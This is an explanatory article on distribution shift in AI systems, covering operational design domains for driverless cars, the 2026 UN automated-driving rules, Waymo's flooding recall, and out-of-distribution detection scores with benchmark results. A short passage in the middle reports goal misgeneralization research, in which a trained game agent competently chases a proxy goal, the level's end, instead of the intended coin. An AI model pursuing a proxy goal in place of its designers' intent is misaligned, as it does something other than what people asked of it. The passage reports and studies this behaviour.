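# Operational design domains, out-of-distribution detection and goal misgeneralization: three views of distribution shift

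## Distribution shift and three ways of handling it

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which developers train or test an AI system and the conditions in which people use it. For example, people may use a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings in a noisy street, or a vision system trained on daytime images at night. These systems learn patterns from examples, and a pattern that holds throughout the examples can fail outside them.

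Statisticians had studied versions of distribution shift for decades before Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) put it on the AI safety agenda in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, as one of five research problems about accidents. They illustrate it with a fictional cleaning robot. Harsh cleaning materials that worked on factory floors could do a lot of harm in an office, and a robot that had never met a pet might try to wash one with soap. They worried most that a system can perform badly under new conditions while reporting high confidence. They therefore wanted systems that often perform well despite the shift, and that detect when they are performing badly so that they can act conservatively or ask a person.

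### What a test score covers

Let $x$ stand for an input, such as a camera image, and $y$ for the correct answer, such as "flooded lane". The training distribution $P$ gives the probability with which each pair $(x, y)$ turns up in the data the system learns from. The deployment distribution $Q$ gives the same probabilities for the world in which the system works. A loss $\ell(f(x), y)$ measures how bad the answer of a model $f$ is; in the simplest version it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The expected loss is the average under each distribution:

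$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x),y)], \qquad R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(f(x),y)].$$

With the 0-or-1 loss, $R_P$ and $R_Q$ are error rates. Developers usually test a model on examples held back from training but drawn from the same source, so the test estimates $R_P$, while users experience $R_Q$.

A low $R_P$ alone puts no limit on $R_Q$. Suppose $f$ is right on every input that can occur under $P$ and wrong on every other input. If only those other inputs occur under $Q$, the error rate goes from 0 to 100%. Even when the inputs are the same, the correct answers may differ under $Q$.

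Unlabelled data from the new setting is easy to collect, but it is not enough to determine a classifier's accuracy there. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) considers a tester who knows $P$ completely and knows how often each input occurs under $Q$, but not the correct answers for those inputs. It proves that the tester can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on $Q$ only if some assumption about the shift already determines the correct answers.

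In one example, the inputs form two overlapping clusters whose proportions change between training and use. This could be *covariate shift*, where some inputs have become more common but the probability of each answer, given the input, has stayed the same. It could also be *label shift*, where one class of answer has become more common but the inputs within each class look the same as before. Both readings fit everything the tester can observe but imply different error rates, so a method that estimates the error correctly under one reading will be wrong under the other.

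Theorists derive bounds on $R_Q$, typically of the form "$R_P$ plus a measure of how far $Q$ lies from $P$". *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) attempts to extend these bounds to noisy labels. The distance term is the difficulty, since it depends on facts about $Q$. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) states that bounding error under shift is "fundamentally impossible without assumptions".

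Many models still transfer well under shift. Garg and colleagues' method, which estimates a model's accuracy from its confidence, gave estimates two to four times more accurate than earlier methods across a range of benchmarks. But their theorem shows that the method must fail on some shifts, so it is useful to know what sort of change is likely.

### Four kinds of shift

*A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) describes data by its attributes, which for a road scene might be weather, time of day and type of junction, and treats a shift as a new mixture of attributes. This scheme gives three kinds of shift and doesn't cover a fourth, in which the correct answer changes.

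Distribution shift looks mildest when familiar inputs appear in new proportions. Waymo designs its driverless taxis to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, though a car will occasionally request a confirmation check before it proceeds. In December 2025 a power cut darkened signals across San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on one Saturday, but they met so many at once that the requests spiked and formed a backlog, and some of the delays added to the congestion.

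Inputs the system has never seen are the limiting case, where an attribute has probability zero under $P$ and more than zero under $Q$. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night, when brightness and contrast are different. The practical difference between rare and unseen inputs is large, because a developer with a few night images can at least measure how badly the model performs on them.

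The correct answer for an input can also change while the input stays the same, which is called *concept shift*. For example, a driver at a red light with a clear crossing may turn right in most of the United States, but in New York City the turn is illegal unless a sign permits it, even though the camera image may be identical. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) describes a related case in traffic-signal control. The controller's input is the number of vehicles in each lane, and when traffic patterns change, the same count can be followed by quite different traffic at the junction over the next few minutes. Examining the input more closely does not help in such cases, because the input has not changed.

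Finally, two features that always occurred together in training may not do so after deployment. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a network that learns to drive by copying a human. Its camera view includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light and the braking coincide in the recordings, so "brake when the light is on" fits the data very well. The rule is useless on the road, because the light comes on only once the network brakes. A network trained with the dashboard masked out has to respond to what is on the road, such as a pedestrian, and therefore drives better.

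The dashboard is a thought experiment, but de Haan and colleagues also reproduce measurements from simulated driving that fit the pattern. A network given the car's recent path predicted held-out human driving better than one without it. When the two networks drove, the first covered about half the distance and averaged nearly twice as many collisions, though results varied widely between runs. Part of the reason is that a driving system helps create its own $Q$, because its actions determine what it encounters next, and those situations drift away from the ones a human driver would have produced.

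The weakness persists in newer planners. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audited SparseDrive, which also learned by imitation and plans a path from sensor data. The audit removed objects from SparseDrive's scene representation one at a time and measured how far the plan moved. On average, objects that could physically affect the car had 9.5 times the influence of objects that could not. In individual frames, however, an irrelevant object shifted the plan as much as a relevant one. Suppressing the irrelevant objects changed the standard measures of error by less than 0.1 metres, so those measures are a poor way to detect the problem.

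Real shifts usually combine several kinds, and *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) studies Wiles and colleagues' three kinds in combination. Wiles and colleagues trained more than 85,000 models to compare 19 methods. They found that pretraining and data augmentation often help, but that no method is consistently best across datasets and shifts.

### Dry roads and flooded roads

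A small calculation shows how much a change of proportions can do by itself. Suppose a perception system is 99% accurate on dry roads and 70% accurate on flooded ones, and that 0.1% of the images in its test set show flooding. Its total error is

$$0.999 \times 1\% + 0.001 \times 30\% \approx 1.03\%.$$

Now a wet season raises the flooded share to 5%, and nothing else changes:

$$0.95 \times 1\% + 0.05 \times 30\% = 2.45\%.$$

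The error rate has more than doubled, even though the software and its accuracy in each condition have not changed. Flooded roads now cause about 61% of the mistakes, up from about 3%.

The original score barely reflected how well the system handled floods. A test set of 10,000 images would include about ten flooded roads, and the system would get roughly three of them wrong, along with a hundred dry roads. If it had failed on all ten, the total error would have been 1.10% instead of 1.03%, a difference that is easy to overlook. In the wet season, failing on every flooded image would raise the error rate to 5.95%.

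This is also the easiest kind of shift to handle, because the developer can predict the new error by reweighting the old test results, counting each flooded image fifty times and each dry one slightly less than once. The prediction requires knowing the new share of flooded images, and it holds only if the 70% figure stays the same. Amodei and colleagues point out that reweighted estimates become extremely noisy when $P$ and $Q$ are far apart. Here the correction depends on just ten flooded images. If the season brings deeper water than any in the test set, the 70% figure no longer applies.

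A perception error rate also doesn't measure what the vehicle does next. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes an unoccupied Waymo car that came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on April 20, 2026. The car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down, and drove on. In the calculation above, that detection would count as a success. Waymo recalled 3,791 driving systems. Its interim remedy, applied the same day, used weather-related controls and map changes to keep the cars off faster roads at places and times with an elevated risk of flooding.

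### Three questions

Waymo's interim remedy sets **which conditions the system may meet**. Automotive engineers call the stated conditions under which a system is designed to operate its operational design domain, or ODD. The term's standard source is J3016, which the engineering society SAE International first issued in January 2014. The revision, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016), made "operational design domain" the preferred term for much of what the first version had called a "driving mode". The current definition, from SAE International (2021), covers restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular road or traffic features. One example is a vehicle that operates only within a military base, in daylight, and at no more than 25 mph.

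Machine learning researchers instead asked **whether an input is unlike the training data**. An input is in-distribution if it resembles what $P$ would produce and out-of-distribution, or OOD, if it does not. (OOD should not be confused with ODD, which is a designer's statement about the world.) Researchers had long worked on detecting anomalies, but *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) gave the task a standard form for neural networks, with shared tests and a simple method to beat. It showed that a classifier's stated confidence is a poor guide when taken at face value. Given random noise, a network that recognises handwritten digits assigned its answer 91% probability on average. Confidence still tended to be lower on unfamiliar inputs, and the baseline method uses that difference to detect them. In this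 tradition, an OOD detector is a function that scores how unlike the training data an input is and flags the input if the score passes a threshold.

Alignment researchers, who study whether AI systems do what their designers intend, also ask what a system will pursue when conditions change. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways a trained agent can fail under shift. In a capability failure, the agent becomes incompetent, for example because a change of contrast garbles what it sees. In goal misgeneralization, it stays competent but pursues the wrong goal. The researchers trained an agent on a game in which the coin was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end. Reaching the end was a proxy goal, one that matches the intended goal in training but not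 elsewhere. The experiment is therefore another example of the fourth kind of shift, this time involving a goal rather than a brake light.

Langosco and colleagues first called this "objective robustness failure". They took the current name from *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Shah and colleagues, which extends the idea to any learning system. Under that paper's definition, a system's goal has misgeneralized if the system could have done what was intended but its behaviour fits some other goal instead. The system doesn't need to contain a represented goal or want anything.

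Goal misgeneralization does not fit neatly into the 2016 classification by Amodei and colleagues, which separated accidents caused by a wrong objective from accidents caused by faulty learning and put distributional shift in the second group. In goal misgeneralization, a shift triggers the failure and the designer's objective may be correct, yet the system behaves as though it had been given the wrong one.

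### Systems without a list of tasks

A self-driving car has one task, though a hard one, while a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, is built for many tasks that its developer does not list in advance. One customer uses it to summarise contracts, another to write software, and a third to operate a computer. How customers use the model determines its $Q$. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that deployment can introduce users, tasks, tools and interactions that were absent from both training and evaluation.

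J3016 ranks driving automation from level 0 to level 5, and the ISO standard *Road Vehicles*, which sets out how to specify an ODD, treats the domain of a level 5 system as unlimited. Such a system has no boundary at which to hand over control or stop. A general-purpose model starts out in much the same position, and it is not limited to a single task such as driving.

People still want to limit what a general-purpose model does, for two reasons. First, designers can hard-code protection against known dangers, but Amodei and colleagues observed that this works well only when few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand. They doubted it would be enough for something like a power grid. Second, more capable systems operate further from their training data. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) predicts that behaviour on complex tasks will depend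 increasingly on how a system generalises to situations unlike those it learned from. A scope restriction, meaning any measure that confines a general-purpose model to a stated set of tasks, inputs, outputs or actions, would give developers something definite to test against, but it would also have to exclude some of the uses for which people want such a model.

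## How automated driving bounds where a system may operate

Under J3016, an ODD can belong to a whole driving automation system or to one of its features, so a car with one feature for motorways and another for parking has two ODDs. J3016 leaves their limits to the developer, but regulators sometimes set an outer limit. DGITM's *ODD description elements* (2022), a French transport ministry document, quotes a definition for automated lane-keeping systems that confines the ODD to boundaries set in the regulation.

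*Road Vehicles* (ISO 34503, 2023) gives developers a shared vocabulary for these conditions. Scenery covers the fixed surroundings, such as zones, road types and junctions, along with temporary structures. Environmental conditions include temperature, wind, rain, snow, airborne particles, light and connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself. The standard also provides a format for ODD statements, which can include a condition, exclude it, or permit it only when another condition holds. Under the standard, boundaries should be objective, such as a rainfall limit in millimetres per hour rather than "no heavy rain".

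Here is a small invented ODD for a driverless taxi. Let $R$ be the type of road, $L$ its speed limit in mph, $r$ the rain rate in mm/h and $E$ the light level in lux. The current conditions $c = (R, L, r, E)$ lie inside the ODD when the following statement is true, with $\wedge$ for "and" and $\vee$ for "or":

$$D(c) = (R \in \{\text{residential}, \text{arterial}\}) \wedge (L \le 40) \wedge (E \ge 50) \wedge \big[(L \le 25 \wedge r \le 8) \vee (L > 25 \wedge r \le 3)\big]$$

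The last bracket is a conditional statement that permits less rain on faster roads. In daylight, the taxi may drive on a 35 mph road in rain at 2 mm/h but not at 4 mm/h. At 4 mm/h it may still use a 25 mph street. It can therefore leave its ODD by turning onto a faster road as well as by driving into heavier rain, and its route planner has to allow for both.

### From specification to safe stop

After specifying $D$, the developer gathers evidence inside it from simulation, test tracks and public roads. The developer should pay particular attention to the edges, and should have seen the taxi handle 3 mm/h of rain on a 40 mph road before setting the limit there. In service, an ODD monitor repeatedly evaluates $D(c)$ using sensors, maps and weather data.

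An ODD exit occurs when $D(c)$ turns false. At level 3 automation, the system then prompts a person in the vehicle to take over, while at level 4 it must carry out the fallback without relying on anyone. If nobody takes over, the fallback aims for a minimal risk condition, which the new United Nations rules call a "mitigated risk condition". According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, Canada has proposed listing three examples in those rules: stopped in the lane, stopped on the shoulder and stopped in a parking spot. Some of these are much safer than others, and the best one the car can reach depends on where it is when the exit occurs.

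Developers usually want to widen the domain later. If trials show that the taxi copes with 5 mm/h on 35 mph roads, they can raise the limit and repeat the cycle at the new edge. Expanding to another city is less clear-cut, because the new streets may satisfy every condition in $D$. Draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) would then let the ODD stand, provided that the manufacturer has considered the conditions in the new area. But if traffic laws or behaviour differ from those the system has shown it can handle, the manufacturer would have to amend the safety case, the structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated context. A taxi moving from San Francisco to New York City would need such an amendment simply because the rules on turning right on red differ.

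### The safety argument

A safety argument based on an operational design domain (ODD) has three premises: the risk is acceptable inside the domain, the system recognises in time when it is leaving the domain, and the fallback is safe. If all three hold, the risk of the whole operation is acceptable, even though nobody has shown that the system can drive outside its ODD.

A rough formula shows how the premises interact. Let $h$ be the rate of harmful events per hour inside the domain and $\lambda$ the number of exits per hour. Let $m$ be the share of exits that the monitor misses or catches too late. Finally, let $f$ be the chance of harm in a fallback and $u$ the chance of harm after a missed exit. If the car spends nearly all its time inside the domain, the total rate is about

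$$H \approx h + \lambda\,[(1-m)f + m\,u].$$

Suppose that $h$ is one harmful event per million hours, that an exit occurs every 100 hours, and that the monitor misses 1% of exits. Suppose also that one in 100,000 fallbacks and one in 1,000 missed exits cause harm. Then $H$ is about 1.2 events per million hours, most of them inside the domain.

Now let the first premise be false, with a true risk inside the domain ten times the developer's estimate. $H$ rises to 10.2, and neither the monitor nor the fallback does anything about it, because $D(c)$ is true throughout. The invented ODD has exactly this weakness. It limits the rain rate but not the depth of water on the road, so a street that is still flooded an hour after the rain stops counts as inside. (Standing water on a fast road was the hazard behind Waymo's 2026 recall.)

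If the second premise fails and the monitor misses half of all exits, $H$ is about 6. Detecting an exit late can be as bad as missing it. At 40 mph a car covers about 18 metres a second, so it travels 180 metres during a ten-second handover, which is too far if a cloudburst begins 100 metres ahead. A map shows the end of a permitted road minutes before the car reaches it, but a change in weather may be detectable only a few seconds ahead. Developers can compensate by starting the fallback before the limit, for example at 2 mm/h of rain instead of 3, but the car will then stop more often.

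Unsafe fallbacks cause the most harm in this example. If one fallback in 1,000 causes harm, $H$ reaches 11. An unsafe fallback might stop the car in a fast lane or hand control to someone who is not ready. In September 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed that a feature with a human fallback user should bring the car to a mitigated risk condition itself when too little time remains for a handover. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group postponed deciding what to do when a car's stopping place may have contributed to a collision.

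The formula also shows that a narrower domain is not always safer. If the developer tightens the rain limit so far that exits become ten times as frequent, exits contribute 2 harmful events per million hours. The total then exceeds the original 1.2 even if the tighter limit removes every risk inside the domain. Exits also tend to happen together, which a single average value of $f$ does not capture. One storm can push every taxi in a city out of its ODD within minutes, much as the San Francisco power cut produced a backlog of confirmation requests, and thirty cars may not be able to stop at a kerb that has room for one.

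### The 2026 United Nations rules

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on June 24, 2026. The rules come in two texts because countries belong to two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Each member of the 1998 agreement decides through its own domestic process how much of the text to adopt.

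Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members of it on July 30, and it takes effect unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months. It could take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the January draft of the global regulation, gives the clearest account of how the ODD must be described. The draft requires manufacturers to describe the domain's geographic limits, its roads (type, condition and speed limit), its weather and lighting, and the other road users and traffic the system will meet. These headings correspond closely to the ISO taxonomy. The draft's performance requirements are general rather than numerical. For example, "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision".

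According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the overall standard, which is that the system must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. A manufacturer may thus choose a wide or narrow domain, but must defend the choice to an authority or, in a self-certifying country, take responsibility for it.

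A guidance document that accompanies both texts is more specific about behaviour at the boundary, though the forum will not vote on it until March 2027. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises a clarification that SAE International proposed in April 2026 to correct a draft that had suggested a lower standard for features without a human fallback user. Under the proposal, features with or without a fallback user must aim to stop the vehicle in a safe location and in compliance with traffic rules after an ODD exit.

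A proposed revision to the guidance's entry on operation outside the ODD replaces "violation" with "failure to meet the ODD conditions", as GlobalAutoRegs notes, and refers to a feature rather than the whole driving system. A British paper from September listed open questions about what happens after a vehicle leaves the ODD, including whether the feature should deactivate and what the vehicle should record. The description of the ODD is also on the list of topics for a second phase of drafting, which begins in The Hague on December 7, 2026. The rules require manufacturers to state a boundary and plan for crossing it, but leave much of the detail to guidance and later amendments.

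### Experts, data and the search for failures

Neither text gives a method for finding the right boundary. Traditionally, experts draw it early in development, using standards such as ISO 34503. They choose the attributes, set a range for each and specify the dependencies between them. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) consider this approach effective where people understand the environment and the system well. Ranges are often easy to state. An aircraft, for example, has a known maximum altitude. Dependencies are much harder, and the researchers consider some, particularly those involving the weather, almost impossible to define in advance.

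The alternative is to start from recorded data. Kaakai and colleagues did this for aviation in 2023. They described an ODD by its parameters and sorted the data that a machine-learning component could encounter in flight. Their running example was the flight envelope, the range of speeds and altitudes at which an aircraft can fly safely. Christensen and colleagues wanted a method that also gives the same boundary regardless of the order of the data, and a formal way to compare two ODDs.

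A convex hull is the obvious way to turn data points into a region. It encloses them like a rubber band around pins, so it can also include conditions outside the ODD. The taxi's records, for example, might include 8 mm/h of rain on a 25 mph street, 3 mm/h on a 40 mph road and plenty of dry driving on both. A hull around those points contains a 35 mph road at 4 mm/h, which the ODD excludes.

Christensen and colleagues instead place a smooth bump, called a kernel, on each recorded condition $x_i$. Its height at another condition $x$ is

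$$\alpha_i(x) = \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(x-x_i)^{\top}\Sigma_i^{-1}(x-x_i)\right),$$

which is 1 at the recorded condition and falls towards 0 with distance. The matrix $\Sigma_i$ sets how fast it falls along each parameter. The bumps then combine into one score:

$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i}\big(1-\alpha_i(x)\big).$$

A condition is inside the ODD if its score $\alpha(x)$ reaches a threshold $\zeta$. A condition two length scales from a single recorded condition scores 0.14. If there is a second recorded condition at the same distance, the score rises to 0.25, so a threshold of 0.2 would admit the condition only in the second case. The developer sets $\zeta$ using held-out data and a limit on how many good conditions may be wrongly excluded. If a condition known to be outside the ODD scores too high, the algorithm shrinks the bump that contributes most to the score and repeats this until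 every such condition scores below the threshold.

Validation covered synthetic benchmarks and an aviation case, and a proof shows that the region's volume converges to the true domain's under stated assumptions. The same data always produce the same boundary, which is useful to a certifier. But someone still has to decide which records count as inside the domain, and the method then extends that judgement to nearby conditions without measuring how well the system performs there. The comparison excludes neural-network OOD detectors because a learned detector would need its own training, assurance and, eventually, ODD.

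In the kernel method, the number of times an aircraft met a condition has no effect on the boundary. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, argues that frequency should be included because, as with the flooded roads, a total score depends on the mix of test cases. In Wiesbrock's example, a classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses mostly cats and reports 94% accuracy, and another uses mostly dogs and reports 86%. Both testers cover the whole domain, but neither figure matches the classifier's 90.7% accuracy on Germany's actual mix of cats and dogs.

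Wiesbrock adds probabilities to an expert's description of the operational design domain. The expert states how common each attribute is on its own and uses functions to describe dependencies, such as how temperature depends on season. Algorithms then build a full probability model, which testers can use to draw representative cases and calculate when they have run enough. Wiesbrock demonstrates the modeling on automatic train operation, where the system has to detect obstacles on the track.

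A representative sample still provides little evidence about rare conditions. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs 2,995 independent passes in a row. If 0.1% of driving takes place in floods, only about three of those passes would involve a flood. The first premise could then be true on average but false on every flooded street, so a developer needs separate tests for rare and dangerous conditions.

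*AutoODD* (Martin, Patrikar and Scherer, 2025) uses a language model to search for conditions under which another model fails, without access to that model's internals or training data. The language model picks one keyword from each of several categories, such as "snow" or "tall mountains". Software turns the keywords into a test image, the model under test passes or fails, and a statistical model updates its estimate of where failures are likely. In a set fraction of steps, such as one in ten, the statistical model overrides the language model's choice.

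The researchers first planted failures in a classifier of coloured handwritten digits, with 100 combinations of digit and colour. The search found the pattern quickly when they removed one digit or one colour from the training data, but did much worse when they removed ten random combinations, because no pattern connected them. The researchers then searched 1,440 combinations of weather, season, cloud, background and time of day for failures in AirTrack, a system that detects other aircraft on camera. The search found failures faster with the statistical overrides than with random ones, and it found many more than the language model did without overrides.

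This method tests the system itself, so it can show that an expert drew the boundary too wide. It is weaker at confirming a boundary because it can miss failures, especially scattered ones. The AirTrack scenes were generated images with recorded aircraft tracks added, so some failures may come from the images rather than the weather.

### Conditions that nobody listed

A more basic objection to the taxonomy and all its alternatives is that people can list only the conditions they have thought of. Christensen and colleagues' method finds the boundary within parameters that somebody chose to record. Wiesbrock's probabilities cover only the items on an expert's list. The AirTrack experiment included only twilight, afternoon and sunset as times of day, so no number of queries could have revealed a failure at night. Martin and colleagues list removing this dependence on a human expert as future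 work.

Even a careful list of operating conditions can omit how other drivers behave. According to GlobalAutoRegs, WMG, a research department at the University of Warwick, pointed out in April 2026 that an ODD does not define traffic behaviour, and that a sentence in the draft UN guidance wrongly assumed that it did. The invented ODD would not distinguish between two cities with the same roads, weather and traffic density, even if drivers in only one of them routinely ran red lights.

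Supporters of the safety-case approach answer that in-service monitoring can identify unlisted conditions so that they can be added to the list. Under the draft rules that Sidley summarises, manufacturers must monitor their vehicles, investigate safety-relevant occurrences and report them to the authorities, then use what they learn to refine their account of the hazards. For example, a developer whose taxi drives into standing water can add water depth to $D$, or keep its taxis off flood-prone roads until their sensors can measure the depth.

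This reply is stronger for a fleet than for a single car. If 3,000 taxis each drive fifteen hours a day, the fleet drives 45,000 hours a day and will meet a hazard that occurs once in ten million hours about every seven months. One report can then lead to a correction for the whole fleet. But someone has to meet the hazard first, and if it is severe, that encounter may be fatal.

Near misses can provide earlier warning. In a paper that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, the European Commission tested two simple indicators on American driving records with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832. But these indicators, too, are limited to hazards their designers thought of. A taxi heading for deep water on an empty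 road has no vehicle ahead, so neither indicator would give a warning.

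## How out-of-distribution detectors score an input

The developer of an OOD detector gives it examples of ordinary inputs, so it does not need a list of hazards. It flags any input that differs enough from those examples, including, in principle, inputs from conditions that nobody thought to list.

### A score and a threshold

The detector computes a score $s(x)$ for each input $x$, with higher scores for less familiar inputs. It flags $x$ if $s(x) \ge \lambda$ and accepts it otherwise. Developers can set the threshold $\lambda$ using in-distribution data alone. For example, they might score 10,000 ordinary images that the network did not train on and choose $\lambda$ so that 500 of them score at or above it. This sets the false alarm rate on ordinary inputs to about 5%. Developers still don't know what share of unfamiliar inputs the detector will catch, because that depends on what those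 inputs turn out to be.

To estimate that share, researchers add a second dataset that they regard as OOD. They usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC, which is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution one, counting ties as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr[s(x_{\text{out}}) > s(x_{\text{in}})] + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr[s(x_{\text{out}}) = s(x_{\text{in}})].$$

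A detector that guesses scores 50% and a perfect one scores 100%. No threshold enters the calculation.

The false positive rate at 95% true positives, or FPR@95, measures a detector's performance at one threshold. Researchers disagree about which inputs are the "positives". Many papers use the term for in-distribution inputs, so FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of in-distribution ones. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses it for OOD inputs, so FPR@95 is the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of OOD ones. Lower is better under both conventions. The FPR@95 figures below follow the first convention unless stated otherwise.

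### From logits to distances

Researchers introduced the main scores between 2016 and 2022, mostly for image classifiers. A classifier's earlier layers turn an image into a long list of numbers called features. Its last layer turns the features into one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}.$$

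Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline uses the classifier's confidence, which is its maximum softmax probability:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = 1 - \max_c p_c.$$

Adding the same number to every logit leaves this score unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose one image produces the logits (4, 1, 0) and another produces (8, 5, 4). The top probability for the first image is $e^4/(e^4+e^1+e^0) = 54.60/58.32 \approx 0.94$. The second image's logits are each 4 higher, so its top probability is also 0.94.

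The energy score, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020, keeps the overall level:

$$s_{\text{energy}}(x) = -\log \sum_c e^{z_c}.$$

The energy score is about −4.07 for the first image and −8.07 for the second. Familiar images tend to contain more of the patterns that the network has learned to respond to and so produce larger logits, which makes the first image more suspicious. However, the energy score ignores how the total is divided among the classes. Three equal logits of 6.97 also give −8.07, even though the classifier then assigns all three classes the same probability.

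Both scores miss any information that the last layer discards. Kimin Lee and colleagues went back a step in 2018 and compared the features $\phi(x)$ with those of the training data. Their method computes the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and a shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how widely the features vary and which ones vary together. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

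$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_c\, (\phi(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu_c).$$

The Mahalanobis score measures distance relative to the normal spread of the features. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 3, a deviation of 3 adds 9 to the score in the first feature but only 1 in the second. The method assumes that every class forms an elliptical cloud of the same shape, and ignores any other structure. The length of the feature vector can also distort the score. Müller and Hein's *Mahalanobis++* (2025) shows that OOD images with short feature vectors went undetected, and that scaling all vectors to the same length made these images detectable.

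Nearest-neighbour detection, which Sun and colleagues proposed in 2022, makes no assumption about shape. It stores the training features, scaled to length 1, and measures the distance from the new input to the $k$-th closest of them:

$$s_{k\text{NN}}(x) = \lVert \hat\phi(x) - \hat\phi_{(k)} \rVert.$$

With $k = 50$, an input scores as familiar only if it has fifty fairly close neighbours, so one odd training image has little effect. The score ignores class labels and gives every direction in feature space equal weight. Zhang and colleagues list it among the methods that can be orders of magnitude slower than the simplest scores, and warn that the stored features could expose private training data.

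Developers can add any of these scores to a finished classifier. Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2018, changes the training instead. The developer collects a set of example outliers and minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{in}}\,[\ell(f(x),y)] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \text{out}}\,[\ell(f(x'),u)],$$

where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss and $u$ gives every class the same probability. The first term teaches the classifier its task, and the second teaches it to be undecided about outliers. The weight $\beta$ balances them. A simple score such as maximum softmax probability can then pick out inputs that resemble the outliers.

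Outlier exposure doesn't directly teach a network about kinds of outlier missing from its training, and it can lower accuracy on familiar classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained the same small network with and without outlier exposure. With it, detection improved on most of their test sets but not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the photographs they had used as outliers. Accuracy on altered images of familiar classes fell by more than 10%.

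### Near and far

OpenOOD v1.5 compares about 40 methods on shared tests. Each test starts with a classifier for a fixed list of classes and adds images from other classes, which Zhang and colleagues divide into "near" and "far". For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as birds and trucks, the near images show other objects, and the far images show digits, textures and scenery. For ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand classes, they grouped the datasets by how hard they were for existing detectors, so the performance gap between near and far partly results from the grouping itself. The benchmark also provides separate OOD images for tuning, since earlier papers had often tuned their detectors on the test images.

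These are the AUROC results, in per cent, for the scores described above:

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8 | 96.0 | not tested | not tested |

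No method is best on every test. Nearest-neighbour distance outperforms the 2016 baseline on both CIFAR-10 tests but does worse on near images for ImageNet, where the best combination of methods reached only 82.2%. Outlier exposure has no ImageNet result because it is hard to find training outliers that do not overlap with the test images. It did very well on near images for CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes, though Zhang and colleagues point out that its training outliers resembled one of the test sets.

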